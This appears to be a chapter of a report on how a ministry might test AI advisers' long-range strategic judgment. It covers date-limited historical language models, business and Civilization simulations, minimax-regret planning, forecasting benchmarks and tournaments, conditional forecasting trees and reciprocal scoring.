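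A developer's stated cutoff date is only a rough guide to where a model's training data ends. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November meeting. A careful tester would use only events from at least several months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

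A backtest can reward gambling even when no information about the outcomes leaks to the adviser. Suppose that 100 questions from 2023 all depend on who will win the next American presidential election, and both candidates seem equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler picks one candidate, confidently answers every question as if that candidate will win, and scores close to 0 or close to 1. If ten gamblers enter and five pick each candidate, the five who picked the winner will beat every honest forecaster, and a ministry that buys the top-ranked adviser will buy a gambler.

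### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can train a model only on text from before the period it will be tested on, so that it has never read about what happened. Most of this work began in finance, where a model that has read about later events can make a worthless trading rule look profitable. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before its cutoff.

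Comparing such a model with one trained on later text shows how much hindsight inflates a result. *DatedGPT* reports that hindsight is a concern in financial forecasting, while *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest effect when models predicted share returns from news. The second paper suggests that the effect depends on the model and the task, so testers can't assume that a correction from one experiment applies to another.

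*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with models that can hold a conversation, treats the accuracy of a date-limited model as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events were. If a small model with no hindsight can forecast something, it was at least that predictable, but a more capable model might have succeeded where the small one failed.

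A model whose training data ends in 2013 can already be tested on questions with a thirteen-year horizon. Other researchers have used much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Both datasets are much smaller than the tens of trillions of tokens that developers use to train large modern models.

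Luo and colleagues compared five historical models. They asked each model to date and explain events from before its cutoff, and gave it a standard test of everyday common sense on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Period of its text | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Common-sense test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 25.9% |
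| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 36.1% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 49.8% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 65.9% on the common-sense test. Some of its lead came from the questions being in modern English. When Luo and colleagues kept only the questions about timeless subjects such as cooking and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% and talkie 52.3%. But Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the models ministries use, and most of the historical models did far worse.

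The text is scarce, and much of it also contains errors. Every page from before 1931 has to be scanned and converted by software that guesses the letters. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional scans performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

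Old text can contain later knowledge in other ways. An early version of talkie named the laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the current version has some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a long-running publication in the library's collection that was catalogued under the year the series began.

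Measured leakage in TypewriterLM is small, but the model's poor recall makes it look smaller than it is. In one version, by a generous standard, the model recalled only 0.6% of events after its cutoff, but it also recalled only 20.3% of events before the cutoff, which its training text was supposed to cover. If it recalls leaked events about as often as legitimate ones, about 3% of later events may be in its training text.

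Researchers can already use these models for a few tests. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable the wording was according to talkie. The improbability rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is an early attempt to measure how foresight declines for events further in the future, though some of the rise may come from unfamiliar vocabulary. A tester could also use talkie's forecasts about 1950 to compare forecasting procedures over a twenty-year horizon without waiting for the outcomes.

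Testing advice is harder because an adviser has to write. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text scored higher when the researchers measured which answers each model assigned the highest probability, but they did clearly worse than commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

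Historical models will improve. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model could write a readable memo on the coal industry of 1931. Testing it would show a ministry how good that model's advice was, but the ministry would still have to assume that the much larger model it uses behaves similarly.

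The best-known proposal for a date-limited model comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He has suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis calls this the Einstein Test and offers it as a way to recognise human-level AI. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the right idea.

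In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are structurally unable to leap from experience to new axioms, as Einstein did. Hla's result is weak evidence for this, since a small model with poor data would probably fail whether or not Zahavy is right. A success would also need to be interpreted carefully, because one of Hla's clues was Einstein's own thought experiment about a person in a lift, which only someone who already knew the theory would have known to pick.

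A physicist can grade a model's equations by comparing them with Einstein's. If a model trained only on text up to 1911 advised Britain to build fewer battleships, its advice would be much harder to grade, because nobody knows how the next decade would have gone with a smaller fleet.

### A battery company over eight years

In a simulation, the tester can restart the same world and try a different choice, such as a smaller fleet. Business schools have long taught with strategy simulations, and Allen and McDonald (2026) used one to test 34 language models in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*

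The simulation, called Back Bay Battery, puts the player in charge of a battery maker for eight simulated years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of the revenue, and a new type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old batteries whatever the player does. Research on supercapacitors costs money for several years and may never pay off. The company fires a player whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in a single year, or who loses money three years in a row.

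The instructions don't specify whether to aim for profit or growth, so Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. They rescaled each measure so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then took the average. They compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university.

The training data of many models probably included text about the simulation. When Allen and McDonald asked six of them how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed and consistent advice that matched published teaching materials. So the researchers renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. When they asked the same six models about the "EnergyCo" simulation, none gave relevant advice. But this check gave the models only a new name, while a model in the actual test gets eight years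 of data and might recognise the simulation from the pattern.

The models of 2022 and 2023 did badly. OpenAI's o3-mini, a fairly small model from early 2025, did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the students' average. But the leading models of mid-to-late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the smaller models and the students. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned good profits from the old batteries and put little into the new ones. In one explanation, GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology because of its long lead times.

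Allen and McDonald switched off the rule about firing to see whether it explained this, and found much the same pattern. When they told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini overspent, got fired early and did much worse. Up to early 2025, models with higher scores on a graduate-level science test tended to run the company better, but among later models that relationship reversed. A ministry that picks an adviser by its science scores may be using a measure that no longer tracks strategic skill, at least as this simulation defines it.

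The definition can change which model wins. Suppose one model has rescaled scores of 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another gets 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the second model wins by 0.60 to 0.43. If profit counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the first wins by 0.69 to 0.60. Shareholders who planned to sell the company in year eight might choose different weights from its engineers.

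### Playing Civilization

A battery company that only follows a fixed program is a poor model of a rival government. In *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), language models compete with one another in Civilization V, a computer game in which eight players build civilisations over hundreds of turns. A player can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. Each model sets the broad strategy, such as which kind of victory to pursue and how much to emphasise expansion or defence, and the game's built-in AI then moves the armies and builds the cities.

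A game that lasts hundreds of turns produces only one winner, which is very little information. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model on finished games. At every turn, it estimates each player's chance of winning from facts such as population, technology and votes. They averaged these estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and converted the averages into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

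Long-term strategists would love to have a stand-in measure like this, and here the researchers could check it against how the games ended. Its estimates predicted winners better than the game's own score did. But in 146 of 551 games, the player with the best average standing did not win, and Chen and colleagues had to correct for this. Energy policy lacks the fixed rules and hundreds of completed games that Civilization provides to learn from.

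Across 307 games, none of the seven language models consistently beat the game's built-in strategist, which follows rules that volunteers have refined for more than a decade. The built-in strategist is rated 1500. The best language model, Kimi K2.5, reached 1503, and three others came close enough that the difference could be due to chance. A player that chose technologies and policies at random, with its other settings left neutral, reached 1339. On the usual Elo scale, the built-in strategist would do better than this random player about 72% of the time.

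Those ratings measure a model together with its set-up. In half the set-ups, a weaker AI system summarised the state of the game before the language model made its choices. Kimi K2.5 gained 67 points from the summaries and Qwen 3.5 gained 75, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 99. A ministry whose staff give an AI adviser summaries of long reports should therefore test it with those summaries.

The games also revealed habits that would not be visible in a single memo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pursued a scientific victory in nearly 90% of its games, even when a second copy of itself was pursuing the same victory. Most models changed their goal only two to six times per game, usually when they were already losing. The built-in strategist changed its goal about 20 times per game. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as evidence of real-world competence, and advise against using similar systems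 for real decisions at present.

### Whether a simulation rewards its designer's beliefs

Many people would say these scores measure how well a player has guessed the designer's assumptions. Clayton Christensen, who helped write Back Bay Battery, was famous for the theory that established firms fail because they neglect new technologies that start out in small markets. The simulation rewards a balanced bet on such a technology, so a player who has learned the theory will do well whether or not it is true of real battery markets. The MBA students were taking a course on the subject. If the supercapacitor had stayed a niche product, GPT-5's refusal to fund it would have looked prudent.

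Allen and McDonald reply that they want to test whether a model can apply general ideas about strategy to a case it hasn't seen, and that every model faces the same rules. This is a fair defence of comparing the models, but it is less reassuring for a ministry. If the simulated world differs from the real one in important ways, the model that does best in it can still be the wrong adviser.

A more convincing reply is to vary the simulated world. Allen and McDonald recommend programs that generate many scenarios with random but balanced settings. Suppose a tester builds 100 battery markets, and the new technology takes off in only 50 of them. Early customer data give a hint that is right 80% of the time. An adviser that always invests will make the right choice in 50 markets, and so will one that never invests. An adviser that follows the hint will be right in about 80, so the tester can distinguish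 advisers that use the evidence from those that apply the same theory everywhere.

Designers still have to decide which worlds to include and what counts as a hint. If they all went to the same business school, they may build the same mistake into a hundred worlds. Choosing designers who disagree with one another would make this less likely, and publishing the rules after the test would let critics find the assumptions that decided the result.

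### Judging a plan across many futures

Planners can also test a plan, whether a person or an AI wrote it, by simulating it under different conditions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for cases in which people can't agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts run a plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time changing uncertain assumptions such as the price of gas and the growth of demand. They look for the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail. Then they revise the plan to protect against those failures, perhaps by ordering two reactors now with an option on two more, and run it again. Finally, they show the decision-makers which risks remain and what it would cost to remove them.

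Analysts often compare plans by regret. In a given future, a plan's regret is the gap between its benefit and that of the best available plan. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a ministry has estimated the benefits of three energy plans in three futures, in billions of pounds. The regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | Demand soars | Demand grows slowly | Demand stalls | Largest regret |
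|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reactors | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (6) | 6 |
| B: wind and batteries | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 4 (2) | 3 |
| C: gas | 3 (7) | 5 (1) | 6 (0) | 7 |

If demand soars, the best plan yields 10 and gas yields 3, so choosing gas means a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. Plan B is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it never falls more than 3 short of the best plan, so the rule selects it.

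The rule doesn't use probabilities, which helps when nobody trusts them but leaves out useful information when good estimates exist. The same table can show how much the probabilities matter. If the two futures with lower demand are equally likely, plan B has the highest expected benefit when the chance of soaring demand is between about 11% and 57%. The reactors are better above that range, and gas is better below it. Ministers who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it lies within that range.

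Suppose the analysts forgot a fourth future, in which a foreign government stops exporting batteries. The reactors pay 8, gas pays 7, and wind and batteries pay nothing. Adding this future raises Plan B's largest regret from 3 to 8, while A's and C's stay at 6 and 7, so the rule now selects the reactors. A reader of the first table would have had no warning that the choice could change.

Adding an option can also reverse the choice, even if nobody wants that option. Suppose the ministry also considers plan D, which is to build eight reactors, under the three original futures. D pays 14 if demand soars and loses 1 otherwise. Because D does so well when demand soars, it raises plan B's regret in that future to 7. The largest regrets are now 6 for A, 7 for B, 11 for C and 7 for D, so the rule selects A. An adviser who favours reactors could steer a ministry away from wind just by adding an extravagant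 plan to the list.

Other measures are less sensitive to an added future. For example, analysts can count the futures in which a plan does well enough. If the ministry needs a benefit of at least 4, plan B succeeds in all three original futures, C in two and A in one. Adding the battery embargo leaves B and C tied at three out of four, and the reactors do not come out ahead. But the count depends on how the analysts sampled the futures, since including a hundred slight variations on soaring demand would make the reactors look very safe.

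A language model can help to list the futures, but if it also wrote the plan, it may leave the battery embargo out of both. To compare two AI advisers, a ministry could have a separate team write the futures and fix the list of options before seeing either adviser's plan. The team would then calculate each plan's largest regret. It should include people who want to prove the advisers wrong, and it could finish within weeks.

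## Whether short-range accuracy shows long-range judgment

A ministry can also test an AI adviser on real events in the near future. It could ask 200 questions about the next six months, such as whether the central bank will cut interest rates in March, and have the adviser's Brier score before the year is out. A good score is a reason to choose that adviser for advice about energy in 2046 only if the ability to forecast well over months also produces good judgment over decades. The best AI systems now mostly forecast well over months, but there is much less evidence that the same ability produces good long-range judgment.

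### How well AI systems forecast now

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, compares AI systems with them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

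Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A ministry could look up those prices itself, and no market offers a useful price for most questions about 2046. The human score on market questions is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench data.

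A more recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where AI systems compete against ten professional forecasters each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, effectively a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

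AI systems forecast some subjects less accurately than others. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, Alexander cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

All these questions resolve soon. A typical one from Metaculus in spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

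### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Forecasting Tesla's deliveries is very different from judging a strategy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used a task closer to an investor's work, based on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards products that companies hope to make. Every project launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have remembered the result.

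An AI system turned each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the amount raised so far. Forecasters used these summaries to predict which projects would raise the most. The researchers collected all the predictions over three days in autumn 2025 and archived them before the results were known.

Each model compared each of the 30 projects with every other project twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). A project's predicted rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers, who judged three pairs each. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital, ranked the 30 projects on paper. They worked on camera so that they couldn't use AI.

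| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation is 1 when the predicted order matches the actual order exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

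The best model, Gemini, clearly beat the managers, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Because Gemini was the top scorer of 19 models, its score probably also reflects some luck. Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, though, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky score. The comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because they made barely more than one judgment per comparison and each saw only six projects, while every model judged all 30.

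General ability was a poor guide to which model would win. The Claude models finished near the bottom of the AI rankings despite strong results on common benchmarks, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one. Neither pooling the models nor combining them with people beat the best single model, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best.

The experiment is good evidence that some models can pick out popular proposals, which is part of strategy. The three investors' results suggest that people find this hard. In the start-up competition, a model's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with investors' scores, but if those investors were no better at predicting success than these three, the correlation is little evidence that the model can predict it.

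But the result arrived within weeks because it measured only how much money people pledged. A project can raise a lot of money and never deliver its product. The forecasts also didn't affect the projects' prospects, whereas a government's energy strategy changes what its suppliers and rivals do. Finally, the forecasters chose from a list, while a strategist often has to come up with the options.

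The archived rankings could still help test the second premise. Researchers could check in 2027 which products had reached their buyers, and in 2035 which companies were still in business. If the models that best predicted fundraising also best predicted survival, short-range accuracy would have carried over to a ten-year question.

### A tournament about the rest of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to look for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were about the next few years, and others were about threats to humanity by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

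Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

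The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a problem for anyone who uses short-range records to choose a strategist, because an adviser that extended every trend would have matched or beaten the typical superforecaster in this tournament but would be useless for predicting the year a trend breaks.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject, which the overall scores don't show. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

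Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about clean technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A ministry that wants advice on hydrogen should therefore look at an adviser's record on energy technology before its overall score.

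### What a correlation of zero shows

The institute then compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

The correlations compare short-range accuracy with opinions about the long run, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. They therefore can't show that short-range skill is worthless over the long run. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. Two skilled forecasters say 4% and 6%, while two unskilled ones say 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so skill has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the skilled pair are much closer to the best estimate. The correlation would also be zero if skill made no difference at long range, so a zero correlation can't show whether skill helps.

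The measure of skill was also noisy, because it used only 38 questions and several of them depended on the speed of AI progress. Even with all 169 people included, the comparison would probably miss a correlation weaker than about 0.15. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill. The expected correlation in the data would then be 0.4 × √0.1 ≈ 0.13, which researchers could easily mistake for no correlation.

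The result still matters to a minister when one adviser puts a risk at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If one side were plainly right and good forecasters could tell, the most accurate forecasters should have sided with it. They didn't, so the minister can't settle the dispute by asking which adviser has the better record.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030. Researchers can then compare the same people's accuracy over three years and over eight, which will test the second premise much more directly.

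### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Very few people have made precise forecasts 25 years ahead and had them scored. Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of expert political judgment. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate they were.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each country on a list would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secession. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally.

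| | Spread of nuclear weapons | Changes to borders |
|---|---|---|
| How often change happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did better than the other forecasters, and not just by warning indiscriminately. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They even beat a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters.

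These results give the second premise some support on one subject. The nuclear specialists were slightly ahead at five years and stayed ahead over the longer periods. On borders, where specialists had no early lead, everyone's accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast. But two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and the study compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

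Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, and two of them count twice because both groups answered questions about them.

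Some errors came from miscalculating how risks build up over time, as with the flood that has a 1% chance each year. People who estimated a chance of 10% or more over five years usually raised it too little for longer periods, though the nuclear specialists came closest to the right calculation. A language model can do this calculation easily, so it may avoid one of the mistakes that make people less accurate at long range.

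The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, nuclear specialists said 11% on average and the others said 18%. No one used one, so the specialists got better scores. For the next 100 years, the specialists said 40% and the others said 42%, so knowing who had the better record makes almost no difference to the 100-year estimate.

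The specialists' better scores also depended on there being no nuclear war before 2007. If one had broken out, their average Brier score on this question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. An adviser who dismisses a rare disaster will have an excellent record until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score in such cases, because it penalizes people much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

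### When the best model depends on the horizon

AI models make the second premise easier to test, because dozens of them can answer the same questions at several horizons. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models forecast quantities such as population and territory in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. They ranked the models by general ability, using results from many standard AI tests. More capable models tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42).

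Together, those two figures limit how well short-range accuracy could have predicted long-range accuracy. By the formula that linked a model, investors and success, the correlation between the two can be no higher than

(0.67 × −0.42) + √[(1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.42²)] ≈ 0.39,

and it could well be negative. The figures come from only 28 models, so the true limit may be higher.

The reversal, in which more capable models forecast worse, appeared when something grew faster and faster and then stopped. More capable models detected the growth and extended it further, so their highest estimates overshot when the growth stopped. The reversal also appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given Brazilian prices from the late 1980s to forecast, its output included the possibility that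 a currency reform could end the inflation. Its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. When growth was steady, more capable models did better even if a crash followed.

The problem did not show up on the game's yes-or-no questions. More capable models had better Brier scores on these, because a forecaster who is wrong about whether a figure will pass a threshold gets the same penalty however far off the figure is. A ministry planning a power grid for data centres, whose demand has been growing quickly, needs to know how much electricity they will use, so its short-range tests should also ask for a range of amounts.

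The reversal may be less general than the first study suggests. Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested 24 models on Freeciv again in *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026). This time they replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point to compare forecasts with the spread of possible results. More capable models did better at every horizon. The models' high estimates also tended to be too low at long range, the opposite of the earlier error. The two studies share a game and several researchers, so their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either correlation alone.

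The models in the newer study were still less accurate for later dates, with the average error more than doubling from the nearest date to the furthest. No model beat a simple rule that added the average change seen in other games. The rule had an advantage because the models saw only one game, but a human planner would also look at what happened elsewhere.

The best model for forecasting share prices also changed with the horizon in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026). On short horizons, a specially trained model beat GLM-5.3, a general model, by 56.4 to 48.9 (higher is better). On long horizons, GLM-5.3 won by 57.4 to 52.3. Someone who looked only at the short-range scores would have picked the wrong model for the longer forecasts.

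### Early signs of a distant future

A ministry can also test parts of a long-range forecast with short-range forecasts of early-warning indicators, which are things people can observe soon that should make a distant scenario more or less likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can build a track record on the arrival of human-level AI. It describes using those records to judge forecasts on long-range questions as an open problem.

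A conditional tree connects the near event to the distant one. Suppose an adviser gives a 30% chance that national electricity demand will double by 2046. Asked to explain, it names an event that would change its mind, which is data centres using a tenth of the country's electricity by 2029. It gives that event a 30% chance. If it happens, the adviser puts the chance of doubling at 65%, and if it doesn't, at 15%. The branches add up to the original forecast:

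0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30.

A real tree would have more branches, perhaps with a second split in 2034 over the price of batteries. The tree makes the adviser's reasoning easier to challenge. In 2029 the ministry will also know which branch it is on, and can give the 2029 forecast a Brier score. But the 65% and the 15% are still forecasts about 2046, and they contain most of the adviser's long-range judgment.

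The same difficulty arises when a sign appears and someone has to revise a probability. Suppose a ministry gives a scenario a 10% chance, such as a foreign supplier deciding to cut off gas within ten years. An adviser says that if the scenario is true, there is a 60% chance that the supplier will start building a pipeline to other customers by 2028. If it is false, the chance is 20%. The pipeline work begins. By Bayes' rule, the scenario's new probability is

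(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

If no work had begun by the end of 2028, the probability would have fallen to about 5%.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has tested the 60% or the 20%. Small changes to the second figure matter a great deal:

| Chance of the sign if the scenario is true | Chance of the sign if it is false | Probability after the sign appears |
|---|---|---|
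| 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |

A supplier might build the pipeline simply to sell more gas. If suppliers often do this, the second figure should be 40% or higher, and the work is only a weak warning sign.

A good short-range record doesn't solve this, because two advisers can have identical short-range scores and still draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The first adviser's figures imply a 24% chance that work on the pipeline will begin by 2028, and a ministry could check over many similar questions whether such forecasts are accurate. But a second adviser who thought the work had a 6% chance of beginning by then if the scenario was true, and a 26% chance if it was false, would also give 24%. If the work did begin by then, the second adviser would lower the scenario's probability from 10% to 2.5%, while the first would raise it.

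Researchers can estimate these likelihoods when the past contains many similar cases. For example, economists who study financial crises can count how often rapid lending was followed by a crisis and how often it was not. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) describes models that raise an alarm when the estimated probability of a crisis passes a threshold. That threshold should depend on how much policymakers mind missed crises compared with false alarms. Judging a model only by how often it is right would be misleading, because if a crisis occurs in one year out of 20, a model that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time.

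The untested figures matter because they can change whether the government should act. If a missed cut-off would do four times as much harm as an unnecessary alarm, the government should act once the probability of a cut-off passes 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. It should act if there is a 20% chance that the pipeline would appear without any planned cut-off, but not if that chance is 40%. There have been too few gas cut-offs of this kind to determine from past cases which figure is right.

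AI systems have not been especially good at this sort of reasoning. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In the newer Freeciv study, Lee and colleagues told models one true fact about a game's future and let them revise their forecasts. Where the fact made a clear difference, models revised in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged how much to revise, and on average their forecasts got no better. The researchers had set the models to reason as little as possible, so an AI adviser to a ministry might do better with more time to reason.

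Conditional answers can also mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. Suppose an adviser correctly says that electricity is likely to be expensive in 2040 if the government orders reactors. Governments are more likely to order reactors when they already expect high prices, so the reactors may not be the cause. Alexander suggests adding such background facts to the tree as extra branches. An AI system can do this easily, but someone still has to think of the right facts to add.

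A ministry can at least make the untested figures visible by asking several advisers for both likelihoods before anyone knows whether the sign will appear, then calculating the result for the whole range of answers. It should also ask how the signs are related. Two independent signs as strong as the pipeline would raise the scenario's probability from 10% to 50%. But if the second sign is that the supplier has borrowed money to build the same pipeline, it adds almost no information, and the probability should stay near 25%.

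## Agreement and consistency as substitutes for an answer

If a ministry asks five advisers how likely a supplier is to build a new pipeline without planning a gas cut-off, and all five answer 20%, the figure starts to look reliable even though nobody has tested it. Some scoring methods use that intuition and compare each adviser's answers with those of other advisers. Others check whether an adviser's answers are consistent with one another. Neither kind requires knowing the outcome, so a ministry could have a score within days, even for a question about 2046.

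### Predicting the other team

An intersubjective measure is a score based on how well a judge predicts other judges' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose one for questions that may never have a checkable answer. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Teammates can share evidence.
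3. The organisers find each team's median answer.
4. They pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between that person's answer and the other team's median. A smaller distance earns more.

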